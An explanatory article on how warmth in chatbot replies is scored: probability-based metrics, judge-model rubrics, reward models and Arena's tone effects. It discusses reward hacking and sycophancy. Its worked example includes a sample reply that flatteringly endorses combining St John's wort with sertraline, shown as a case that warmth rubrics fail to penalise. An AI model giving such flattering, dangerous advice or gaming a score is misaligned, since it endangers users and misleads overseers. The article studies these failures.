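# Scoring warmth in language model responses: how valid the scores are and how models learn to game them

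## Background: warmth as a trait of text, and why it is scored

In research on language models, warmth is the degree to which a text leads readers to infer friendly, well-meaning intent. It depends more on tone and phrasing than on information, so two replies can state the same facts and leave very different impressions of the writer. Developers care about warmth because millions of people now take personal problems to chatbots. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) point out in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", that Anthropic wants its models to maintain a "warm relationship" with users, and that companion services such as Replika and Character.ai design theirs for friendship and romance.

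A developer who wants a warmer model needs to tell whether one version is warmer than another, across more responses than anyone could read. Developers usually do this by giving each response a numerical score. Ibrahim and colleagues, for instance, used 1,500 prompts to compare five models at several stages of training. They scored the responses with an automatic warmth metric because human ratings of that many responses would have cost too much.

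### Candidates, scores and their uses

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Asking the same question sixteen times therefore usually yields sixteen different candidate responses, some kinder, longer or more accurate than others.

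A scorer then gives each candidate a number. People can do this, but slowly, so developers mostly use other models. A judge model (some papers say "verifier" or "grader") is a language model that scores a response using a rubric or instruction. The rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for what a response should contain or avoid. A reward model is trained on examples instead of being given written criteria. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the training data as prompts, each with one response that people chose and one that they rejected. The reward model learns from these comparisons to predict which response people prefer, and it returns a single number without reasons.

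Developers use the scores in two ways. One is best-of-n selection, in which the model generates n candidate responses and the one with the highest score is kept. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) emphasises that this leaves the underlying model unchanged. It also mentions that related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

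The other use is training, which does change the model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, applied to medicine and science. For each prompt, a strong language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items. The policy, which is the language model being trained, produced 16 responses to the prompt, and a judge model scored them using the rubric. A training algorithm then adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over about 20,000 prompts in each field, many small adjustments make the policy habitually produce whatever the judge rewards.

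In both uses, the number stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. The proxy score is the score that selection or training maximises. Sometimes the proxy score rises while the intended quality stays flat or falls, which researchers call reward hacking. The term does not imply intent, since training favours whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the intended quality.

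Detecting reward hacking requires checking the proxy score, which the model is trained on, against a reference score from a stronger or independent source. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the scores of one judge model, then checked the results against a panel of three stronger models from different model families. They state explicitly that the panel's reference score is not itself the truth. On medical and science questions, the panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, so the panel is a useful check, but all three models could still share the same mistakes.

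### Warmth and competence in social psychology

The definition of warmth comes from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology about how people judge individuals and groups. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, argue that people who meet a stranger judge first whether the stranger means well or ill, and then whether the stranger can act on that intention. The first judgement is of warmth, which includes friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality, and the second is of competence, which includes intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy.

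A group can rate high on one of these judgements and low on the other, and each combination provokes different feelings. In the American surveys that Fiske and colleagues review, respondents admired groups they saw as both warm and competent and pitied groups they saw as warm but incompetent. They envied groups that seemed competent but cold, and felt contempt for groups that seemed to be neither. People appear to sort machines in a similar way. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* cites earlier research that found warmth and competence to be significant dimensions of how people perceive AI agents. Researchers can also reuse the questionnaires for machines. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how friendly, well-intentioned, warm, good-natured and sincere a robot seemed.

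In a chatbot's reply, then, warmth concerns the intentions the reader perceives towards them, while competence concerns the quality of the reply. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, divide warmth into trust and sociability and collect separate ratings for each. This division is useful because a friendly reply full of unearned compliments could plausibly score well on sociability and badly on trust.

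Fiske and colleagues also report that a single mean act can destroy an impression of warmth, but a single kind act does little to repair an impression of coldness, because observers attribute the kindness to the situation. Their evidence is about people, and readers may not judge chatbots the same way. If they do, a stock phrase such as "I'm so sorry to hear that" would seem less warm to readers than a count of such phrases would suggest.

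### Traits that resemble warmth

"Tell me what happened and we'll sort it out together" is an example of a warm sentence. In ordinary text, warmth often appears with several other traits, and a scorer can easily measure one of them instead.

Positivity is cheerful or approving emotional tone. "What a fantastic day to file your taxes!" is positive, but gives the reader little reason to think that the writer wishes them well. A letter of condolence can be warm without being cheerful. Still, the overlap between warmth and positivity is large. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) built the automatic warmth metric that Ibrahim and colleagues later used, and found that texts with high scores on it also contained more words of positive tone. A scorer that measured only cheerfulness might therefore seem to measure warmth fairly well on everyday requests, but go wrong when the user is in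 mourning.

Empathy is the expressed understanding of what another person feels, as in "You sound exhausted after three nights at the hospital." Expressing it doesn't require goodwill, since a fraudster sizing up a victim could say the same thing as a nurse. Empathy adds to warmth when the reader takes it as a sign of goodwill.

Politeness means following social conventions, and a polite sentence can still be rather cold, as in "We thank you for your enquiry and regret that we cannot assist." Cheng and colleagues note that politeness and formality can signal that two people do not know each other, while slang and casual language signal closeness.

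Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, as in "You're right, your boss has no case, so quit today." Some researchers define it more broadly than others. Ibrahim and colleagues count only outputs that affirm a user's stated belief regardless of whether it is correct. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a broader usage, "social" sycophancy, that also includes excessive praise and validation of the user, and notes that whether this is a fault depends on the context.

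The broader usage makes scoring harder, because a kind reply loses marks for being kind if every acknowledgement of a user's feelings counts as sycophancy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by scoring each conversation on two axes: whether the model's judgements follow the evidence, and whether it acknowledges what the user shared without inventing or exaggerating anything. In its hypothetical example, a user insists that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated over it. According to the paper, a good reply says firmly that the earth is round and is kind about the humiliation.

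### Why warmth has no answer key

The answer to a sum is right or wrong whoever reads it, so software can compare a model's answer with the known one and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues treat this as the simplest possible rubric, with a single criterion. Warmth has no known answer to compare with. *Effect of AI empathy perception on employees' prosocial behavior*, a study of workplace AI, defines warmth as a psychological reaction in the person and explicitly not as an intrinsic trait of the system. Readers form an impression of warmth from cues in the text.

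Readers also differ in how much weight they give warmth. Fiske and colleagues report that women give greater priority to detecting it, and that collectivist cultures put more emphasis on the social and moral side of a person. Framing matters too, since students who read about an ambiguous act, such as tutoring a friend, interpreted it in terms of warmth or competence depending on whose perspective the description took. So does the situation, and a reader may find "You've got this!" helpful before a job interview but grating after a funeral.

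Cheng and colleagues asked four annotators to label texts as warm or cold and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for warmth was above 0.4, which they call moderate, compared with more than 0.6 for whether a text sounded human. The annotators were students who knew the project, so a random group of users might well agree less.

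Without an answer key, researchers borrow the vocabulary of psychological measurement. The construct is the quality that a measure's designers want it to capture, as distinct from the number it returns. Reliability is the consistency of a score when the same rater scores a response again or another rater scores it. Ayesh and colleagues, who had four to seven people rate each sentence, split the ratings at random into halves and found that the two halves' averages correlated at 0.76 for trust and 0.68 for sociability. (Their raters judged how social media posts portrayed a politician or a social group, which is an easier thing to pin down, perhaps, than the intentions of a chatbot.)

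Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct for a given use. A reliable score is not necessarily valid; a count of exclamation marks is consistent but would be a poor measure of warmth. Validity also depends on the use, since a score that is good enough for comparing the averages of two models may still be too crude for choosing what to send to one bereaved person.

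### A running example

Suppose a user writes: "My mum died three weeks ago. I'm on sertraline and it isn't touching this. I'm starting St John's wort tomorrow as well, it's natural. Please just tell me that's a good idea."

Taking St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood, with the antidepressant sertraline is a bad idea. The British NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* tells patients not to combine them. *5 Things To Know About St. John's Wort and Depression*, from NCCIH at the US National Institutes of Health, warns that taking the herb with certain antidepressants can cause a potentially life-threatening increase in serotonin, a brain chemical. Cleveland Clinic's *St. John's Wort* names SSRIs, the class that includes sertraline, and identifies the resulting condition as serotonin syndrome, whose effects can appear within minutes or hours.

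Four candidate responses might read as follows.

- A, warm and accurate: "I'm so sorry about your mum. Three weeks is no time at all, and of course you want something that works. I can't tell you this is a good idea, though. St John's wort with sertraline can push your serotonin dangerously high, so please don't start it. Will you ring your doctor or pharmacist in the morning and tell them how bad it still is?"
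- B, warm and wrongly agreeing: "I'm so sorry about your mum. Of course you want something that works, and you've clearly thought about this with real care. Yes, start it tomorrow, and be gentle with yourself."
- C, accurate and curt: "Do not combine them. Risk of serotonin syndrome. Consult a doctor or pharmacist."
- D, full of praise and nearly empty: "What a brave, beautiful message! Your love for your mum shines through every word, and everything you feel is valid. You are so much stronger than you know!"

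Responses A and C give the same warning. Response B opens just as A does but could put the user in hospital. The user might well find B the warmest of the four, while a pharmacist would find it careless. Real models show a similar problem. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained for warmth affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when users expressed sadness. However, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) finds that the effects of warmth vary by task, model and training method.

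Suppose a developer scores the four responses with a simple warmth rubric that gives one point each for mentioning the person who died, affirming the user's feelings, and complimenting the user. These are presence-based criteria, which give credit for what a response contains rather than what it avoids. Response A earns two points because it doesn't compliment the user. The curt response C earns none. The dangerous response B and the empty response D both earn three, and the rubric has no penalty for bad advice or hollow praise. A longer rubric or a better judge model might rank A first, and real rubrics are usually more careful than this one. Still, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy among the known ways policies exploit rubric-based training.

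The example raises three questions about any warmth score. Does the score measure warmth, or the compliments and cheerfulness that often come with it? When a developer generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, what kind of reply do they tend to keep? And when a developer trains the policy on these scores, how does it learn to reply to the next person who is grieving?

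## How a response is turned into a warmth score

A warmth score can come from a calculation on word probabilities, a judge model or a reward model. A reward model learns whatever people preferred. For the other two, someone must first define warmth, and that definition affects every score.

### Scoring warmth from word probabilities

SocioT Warmth, the metric that Cheng and colleagues built and Ibrahim and colleagues later used, assumes that a kind sentence is more likely to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said". It uses GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to compute the probability of a given string of words, not to generate text.

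The software takes the first 300 characters of a response and puts a speaker in front of them. Four of the speakers are warm (friend, lover, mentor and idol) and four are cold (stranger, enemy, examiner and dictator). GPT-2 computes a probability for each of the eight resulting strings, and the software adds up the four warm ones and the four cold ones. It does this 100 times and takes the average, to smooth out noise. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two totals:

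SocioT Warmth = ln (total probability after warm speakers ÷ total probability after cold speakers)

A positive score means the text is more likely after the warm speakers than after the cold ones, and a negative score means the reverse. Any long sentence is extremely improbable after every speaker, so most of that improbability cancels out in the ratio.

In an example with invented numbers, the probabilities of "I'm so sorry about your mum" add up to 6 in a trillion after the warm speakers and 4 in a trillion after the cold ones. The ratio is 1.5 and the score is about 0.41. If the probabilities of "Do not combine them" add up to 2 in a trillion after the warm speakers and 5 in a trillion after the cold ones, the ratio is 0.4 and the score is about −0.92. Real averages can be much closer to zero. For HumT, a companion measure of how human a text sounds, Cheng and colleagues report averages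 of 0.04 and 0.08 for two groups of responses, which correspond to ratios of about 1.04 and 1.08.

To find suitable speakers, Cheng and colleagues had another language model fill the blank in "___ said" before many chatbot replies. Many of its answers were occupations, which reflected the topic of the reply more than its tone, so they used more general words and matched each warm speaker with a cold one of similar topic and genre, such as "idol" with "dictator". Removing single phrases or pairs of phrases did not affect their results.

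They then tested the metric on 60 chatbot outputs and 60 passages of web text, using the majority label from their four annotators for each text. The texts labelled warm had significantly higher average scores than those labelled cold, and the sign of the score matched the label more often than chance would explain. On every social dimension tested, the gap between the two groups was at least 0.78 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.78 means that a random warm text outscores a random cold one about 71 times in 100, so the metric would often be wrong about which of two individual replies is warmer.

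Some of those mistakes are predictable from the formula, which uses the response but not the user's message. "You've got this!" gets the same score before a job interview as after a funeral. Topic also affects the score. Cheng and colleagues list "How do I talk to a friend about their boyfriend?" as an example that scores above zero, though it is about a friend and isn't especially kind. Texts with high warmth scores use "you" and other personal pronouns more often, while texts with low scores contain more long words, articles and political vocabulary. A gentle explanation of how to register for a postal vote might therefore score as colder than it reads.

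The metric uses only the first 300 characters of a response. Response A in the running example is a little longer than that, so the end of its last sentence, which asks the user to tell a doctor how bad things are, has no effect on the score. Many real replies are longer. The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher) reports average lengths of 734 characters for the warm models and 877 for the originals on its test questions. If the responses scored for warmth were about as long, the metric used less than half of the average response. A reply that is sympathetic for the first 300 characters and brusque afterwards would score well.

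The details of such a metric can easily shift. The preprint's main text gives the warm phrase as "The friend said", as in Cheng and colleagues, but its methods section gives "My friend said", which Cheng and colleagues use separately to measure social closeness. Using "My" in the warm phrase and "The" in the cold one would mix warmth with social closeness, so familiarity would raise the score as well as goodwill.

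To create warm training examples, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite existing replies using a prompt that asked for reassurance, validation of feelings, contractions and the inclusive "we". Some of these are surface features that also go with high SocioT scores. A rise in SocioT scores can therefore confirm that the models learned the style in the prompt, but it can't show on its own that users would feel the models wished them well.

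### Asking a judge model for a rating

A judge model receives the user's message along with the response, so it can take account of context such as a funeral the user mentions. It also doesn't need a fixed list of speakers, because the developer describes warmth in ordinary language.

The simplest instruction asks for one overall rating, for example "Rate the warmth of this response from 1 (cold) to 5 (very warm)." This is called holistic scoring. It takes few resources and lets the judge model consider things that no checklist would anticipate, such as a joke that falls flat. But a score of 4 doesn't show what was missing, and the developer can't tell whether the judge model counts good advice as part of warmth. Response B might get a 5 because it sounds loving, or a 2 because a loving person wouldn't give advice that could put someone in hospital.

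A developer can make warmth scores less uncertain by breaking warmth into yes/no criteria. In the description of warmth that Ibrahim and colleagues gave GPT-4o, some items are easy to check, such as the use of contractions, but a cold reply could satisfy them without getting any warmer. Others, such as empathy that is specific to the user's situation, still require the judge model to interpret the reply.

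*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) compares scoring formats. Yes/no checklists are easy to add up but coarse. Written critiques can express much more but are hard to convert into a number. Graded levels with a description of each, such as what separates a 3 from a 4, fall in between.

### Adding up weighted criteria

Once the judge model has answered each question, the software combines the answers using the weights, which are positive for desirable features and negative for undesirable ones. Mahmoud and colleagues use a formula that gives credit for each desirable feature present and each undesirable feature absent:

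score = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all weights)

The minus signs only mark the undesirable features, and the formula drops them before adding. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so scores from short and long rubrics are on the same scale.

Suppose a developer replaces the crude warmth rubric from the running example with a better one. It gives 3 points for acknowledging the user's feeling, 2 for addressing the user in a friendly way and 2 for offering support, and subtracts 2 for unearned praise. The absolute values of these weights add up to 9. A fairly generous judge model might answer as follows.

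| Criterion | Weight | A: warm, accurate | B: warm, wrongly agreeing | C: accurate, curt | D: praise, nearly empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the feeling | 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Friendly address | 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Offers support | 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Unearned praise | −2 | no | no | no | yes |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **1.00** | **0.22** | **0.78** |

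Response A meets all three positive criteria and avoids the negative one, so it gets (3 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 9, or 1.00. Response B also gets 1.00, even though it tells the user to go ahead with a dangerous combination of drugs. Response D loses 2 points for flattery and gets 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78. Response C gets 2 ÷ 9, or 0.22, only because it avoids flattery, so a blank reply would get the same score.

Without the negative criterion, the weights would add up to 7 and A, B and D would all score 1.00, so the scores wouldn't distinguish the thoughtful reply from the gushing one. Even with it, the rubric doesn't separate A from B, because both are warm in tone and the rubric covers only tone.

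The developer could correct this by adding the criterion "gives dangerous advice" with a weight of −9. The total becomes 18 and B drops to 0.50, while A stays at 1.00. D rises to 0.89 and C to 0.61, because both earn 9 points for not being dangerous. The harmful reply, B, now ranks last, as it should, but the score no longer measures warmth, since C is the coldest of the four and scores higher than B. A developer who wants to measure both warmth and safety would do better to keep two separate scores.

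The weights are a matter of judgement, because the arithmetic can't show which ones are right. With the original four criteria, the penalty for praise would have to reach 7 before the curt but useful C scored as high as the empty D. Someone who thinks hollow flattery is worse than no comfort would have to set it above 7.

### Comparing two responses at a time

A judge model can compare two replies to the same message and pick the warmer one, instead of scoring each separately. The result then doesn't depend on how the model interprets a 4, and it is easier to separate replies that would both have scored 5.

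The number of comparisons grows quickly, from 6 pairs for four candidates to 120 for sixteen. Software can instead compare only some of the pairs and fit ratings to the results, as chess federations do to rate players who have never met. The gap between the ratings of two responses or models predicts how often one beats the other.

A rating of this kind is relative, so the warmest of four cold replies still wins its comparisons, and a rating can rise because the competing replies got worse. Pairwise comparison also leaves the problem of defining warmth unsolved. If the only instruction is "Which response is warmer?", B has a fair chance of beating A because it gives the user the answer they begged for.

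### Rubrics for tone in real systems

OpenAI used yes/no criteria for tone as early as 2024, in a method called rule-based rewards (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*). The researchers wanted to control how a chatbot refuses unsafe requests, but had found human annotators hard to instruct. When ranking replies to messages about self-harm, for example, some annotators favoured replies that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people elsewhere.

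The researchers therefore wrote short statements that a reply either satisfies or doesn't, such as that it contains a short apology, or that it contains judgmental language about the user's request or values. One of the safety rules closest to warmth covers messages about self-harm. The ideal reply declines to describe methods but includes an empathetic apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state.

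Mu and colleagues had a judge model answer "yes" or "no" to each statement, and used the probability of "yes" rather than just the answer. An apology that the judge model rates at 0.95 thus counts for more than a borderline one at 0.55, even though the answer to both would be "yes". The method used between 18 and 23 such features, depending on the type of reply wanted. A few of them combined several statements into classes such as "ideal" and "unacceptable".

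The final step added these features to the score of an ordinary reward model, which people's judgements of helpfulness had shaped:

total reward = reward model's score + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

In an example with invented numbers, the reward model gives a refusal a score of 1.20. The refusal has a 0.90 probability of containing an apology, which has a weight of 0.5, and a 0.10 probability of being judgmental, which has a weight of −1. Its total is 1.20 + 0.45 − 0.10, or 1.55. A scolding refusal with the same reward model score, no apology and a 0.90 probability of being judgmental would get 0.30.

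Mu and colleagues generated sets of replies whose correct order they already knew, then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked the replies in that order, rather than picking the weights by hand. Each set contained one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one reply that gave the user the forbidden content. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the resulting model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback about safety. That result concerns refusals, and a company can write a fairly exact policy on how a refusal should sound, which would be much harder to do for condolences.

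The leaderboard for EQ-Bench 3, a benchmark that tests models in difficult role-plays such as family conflicts and tension at work, includes a more direct warmth score. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scores each tested model from 0 to 10 on several traits, including "Warm", which the site defines as "Friendly, kind, and approachable tone." The leaderboard has separate columns for empathy and for "Compliant", the willingness to follow instructions or agree with the user, so readers can check whether models that score high on warmth also score high on compliance.

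However, warmth is not part of the benchmark's main ranking, which comes from pairwise comparisons on eight other dimensions, including demonstrated empathy, depth of insight and "appropriate validation and/or challenge for the scene". The last of these could favour a reply like A, which challenges the user, over one like B, which only validates, but the separate "Warm" column does not assess whether validation or challenge is appropriate.

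EQ-Bench's software can score the same conversations with either a rubric or pairwise comparisons, so the two ways of using a judge model can be compared. According to the EQ-Bench documentation, a rubric run costs about $1.50 in judge-model fees, and a pairwise run costs $10 to $20. The pairwise method separates models much better, particularly near the top, where rubric scores bunch together. It also shortens responses before comparing them, because judge models can favour long answers. The documentation warns that all the scores depend on a single judge model, which may have biases.

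Developers say less about the tone criteria they use in training. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in several technical reports from 2025 and 2026, including the one for Kimi K2, but note that the documentation is often partial. The GLM-5 report lists expressiveness, creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues among its criteria for chat and role-play. Expressiveness overlaps with warmth, but expressive writing isn't always warm. The developers of the speech model Step-Audio-R1.5 use rubrics for things like required content and staying in character, but ordinary preference comparisons for tone and naturalness. This means they don't have to define a pleasant tone in writing, but what counts as pleasant then depends on the preferences of the people or models making the comparisons.

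### What moves the score besides the response

A rubric score depends on the response, but it can also depend heavily on the judge model. Mahmoud and colleagues had several judge models apply the same rubrics to the same responses to 1,000 medical prompts, then compared each judge's answers with the majority vote of a three-model reference panel. GPT-5 agreed with the panel on 92.6% of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini, a much cheaper model, on 82.9%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on only 61.9%. On science questions, the same three models agreed with the panel on 93.0%, 75.8% and 67.5% of the criteria.

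The weaker judge models mostly erred by giving too much credit. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave credit that the panel did not give in 37.1% of its medical judgements, and withheld credit that the panel gave in only 1.0%. GPT-4o-mini also gave too much credit, though much less so. A few such errors can change a warmth score considerably. If a judge model counted "Consult a doctor or pharmacist" as offering support, response C's score would double from 0.22 to 0.44.

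A tendency to answer "yes" does not always raise the score, because a "yes" to a negative criterion takes points away. It would inflate scores most in rubrics with only positive criteria, which were the only kind Mahmoud and colleagues used for training.

Their figures come from medicine and science, where many criteria concern facts that a response either mentions or omits. Judge models may differ more or less on whether a reply sounds friendly. Mu and colleagues offer some evidence from criteria that include tone. They tested judge models of four sizes on 518 replies that they had labelled themselves, and average accuracy rose from 43.8% for the smallest to 93.6% for the largest. The smallest model did worse than a coin toss, which would get about half of the yes/no questions right. These were OpenAI's models of 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current judge models,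 but the pattern fits the later results. Weak judge models are also still tempting to use, because training requires a very large number of judgements and strong models cost more.

Scores can also vary with the phrasing and layout of the rubric and with the form in which the judge model has to answer, which Shan and Shao treat as established. The running example shows how this might happen with warmth. Response B tells the user that "you've clearly thought about this with real care", and the scores in the table are based on the assumption that the judge model accepts this as politeness. A stricter judge model, or one given the criterion "any compliment the user has not earned", would count it as unearned praise, and B would fall from 1.00 to 0.78. The ranking would then look right, with A alone at the top, but B would have lost points for the compliment and none for the advice. Deleting the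 compliment would bring B back to 1.00.

A change of language is an extreme change of wording, and Shan and Shao report that judge models have low consistency across languages, with a kappa of about 0.3. They also point out that respect takes different forms in different languages, such as honorifics in Japanese and Korean. A criterion such as "friendly address" could mean using a first name in one language and avoiding it in another. SocioT has a related limitation, since Cheng and colleagues tested it only on English and GPT-2 reflects mainly American usage. A British reply that offers to "ring" someone's "mum" may well get a different score from its American equivalent.

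The scale limits how finely a score can distinguish between replies. A rating from 1 to 5 has five possible values. The weights in the four-criterion rubric above can produce only eight different scores, even though those scores have two decimal places. If a developer uses this rubric to score sixteen candidates, some are bound to tie, and the developer will need another way to choose between them. The ties would probably be at the top, since most modern chatbots can produce an acknowledgement, a friendly phrase and an offer of help. More levels would help only if the judge model can use them consistently. The probabilities that Mu and colleagues used are another option, since they can separate two replies that would both get a "yes".

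Order can matter because a language model produces its answers one after another, and each answer becomes part of the text on which the next one depends. A judge model that has just answered "yes" to "acknowledges the feeling" may be more likely to answer "yes" to "offers support". Mu and colleagues avoided this by having the judge model answer about each statement separately, which took many more queries. In pairwise comparison, the order of the two responses can affect the result. Order can also influence people, and when Cheng and colleagues asked participants to choose between two chatbot replies, they shuffled the order within each pair. A developer using a judge model can run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdicts differ. With a rubric, the developer can shuffle the criteria, score the same responses again and check how many change rank.

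## Why human choices and reward models favour a positive tone

A reward model can give cheerful replies higher scores even if the people whose choices trained it never thought about tone. The higher scores can come from those choices, from the way training fits a score to them, or from the language model the developer started with.

### Fitting a score to pairs of responses

For each training pair of a chosen and a rejected response, the reward model produces two scores. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the gap between them into a probability:

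P(first response preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = first score − second score

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 0.8 points gives 0.69, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and a score of 1.2 means little without another to compare it with.

During training, the reward model incurs a penalty, or loss, that depends on the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made:

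loss = −ln P(chosen response preferred)

Suppose response A in the running example scores 1.2 and response C scores 0.4. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.37. If the annotator chose C, the loss is 1.17, because the model assigned that choice a probability of only 0.31. Training raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are proportional to the probability the model assigned to the rejected response, so they are more than twice as large in the second case (0.69 against 0.31).

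### How an unrequested trait earns points

The formula has no term for why a person chose a response. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by favouring any trait that is more common among chosen responses than rejected ones, even if nobody chose a response because of that trait.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such traits in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used list formatting, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

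A reward model that could detect only lists would minimise its loss by predicting a 65.5% chance that the response with a list is chosen over one without. This requires a bonus of ln(0.655 ÷ 0.345), or about 0.64 points, for using a list. By the same calculation, jargon would earn about 0.18 points. Cheerful openings would also earn a bonus if they were more common among chosen responses than rejected ones.

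Real reward models detect many traits at once, so the bonus for a positive tone shrinks if the model can detect what the annotators liked. Suppose the cheerful replies in a dataset are also more complete, and the annotators cared only about completeness. A reward model that measured completeness perfectly would give no points for cheerfulness. But completeness is harder to detect than an exclamation mark, so a real model would probably give cheerfulness some points.

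### Tone in Arena's votes

The largest public record of how people respond to tone comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, but fits one rating for each model instead of a score for each response.

A model can earn a high rating because its answers are correct or because they are long and attractively laid out. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula to separate the two. The gap between models A and B became:

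gap = (rating of A − rating of B) + (coefficient 1 × style difference 1) + (coefficient 2 × style difference 2) + …

For length, the style difference is the gap in token count divided by the total tokens in both replies. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Logistic regression fits the ratings and coefficients together. If long replies tend to win whichever model writes them, the length coefficient accounts for that advantage and the ratings of wordy models fall.

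In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the tone of the replies. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, and told it to ignore the user's messages and how happy or sad the subject was. The classes mix warmth with positivity. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful, "positive" meant friendly, supportive and slightly cheerful, and "neutral" meant calm and factual. "Negative" meant slightly dismissive or mildly critical, and "very negative" meant angry or sarcastic.

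Chen and colleagues fitted the regression twice, once with length and formatting included and once with only tone and emojis.

| Feature | Coefficient with length and formatting | Coefficient with tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | +0.0285 | +0.0419 |
| Positive | +0.0146 | +0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | +0.0008 |
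| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Answer length | +0.2381 | |
| Headers | +0.0290 | |
| Lists | +0.0201 | |
| Bold text | +0.0135 | |

The coefficients are more useful for comparing features than for predicting how often a cheerful reply wins. Length has by far the largest coefficient, about eight times that of a very positive tone. Emojis have almost no effect. The gap between very positive and neutral tone is 0.088 when the regression leaves out length and formatting, and 0.054 when it includes them. So more than a third of the apparent advantage of enthusiasm came from other features of enthusiastic replies, such as their length.

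The raw win rates show larger differences. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. Surprisingly, very negative replies beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens when users ask for abuse, for example with "Roast me", and vote for the model that provides it. Unlike the regression, the raw rates don't adjust for model strength, so a strong model that also writes cheerful replies makes cheerfulness look more effective than it is.

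When the regression controlled for style, tone and emojis, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7 rose noticeably.

Chen and colleagues warn that their data are observational and that positive replies may simply be better. A chatbot might sound pleased when it has solved a problem and apologetic when it has failed. The regression controls for each model's average quality but not for differences between one model's good and bad answers, so it would attribute the effect of success to tone.

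They also said that Arena would soon add sentiment control to every category of its leaderboard. The copy of the post on Arena's current site still describes this as a future step. Arena still maintains style-controlled rankings for text. It updated the published data by hand after the user andreferretti reported, in *Text style control is out of sync*, that a recent Gemini model was missing. It is unclear whether Arena now controls for tone, so its current ratings may still reflect the effect of cheerfulness.

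### How much the preference varies

An average coefficient could describe a mild preference that everyone shares or strong preferences that mostly cancel out. In a preliminary draft, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, the economist El Hadi Caoui (2025) tested this with Arena votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025. In his simplest model, a positive tone added 0.177 to the appeal of a reply compared with a neutral tone. Between two otherwise identical replies, the positive one would get about 54% of the votes that went to either.

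Caoui then let preferences vary by user and by prompt. The average effect dropped to 0.054, which means the positive reply would win about 51% of the votes. The standard deviation across users was 0.43. If preferences follow the bell curve his model assumes, about 45% of users would prefer the neutral reply on a typical prompt. A positive tone made little difference on coding prompts, and sometimes reduced a reply's appeal.

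His "positive" class includes phrases such as "insightful question", so some of the effect may come from compliments to the user. Arena's visitors are also more technical than most chatbot users and may have less patience for encouragement than someone who wants advice about a divorce.

### Rewriting a response to change its tone

Researchers can measure how tone affects a reward model's score by changing only the tone of a response and scoring it again. The average change in score over many responses is the causal effect of tone on the reward. Human votes are harder to rerun with a different tone.

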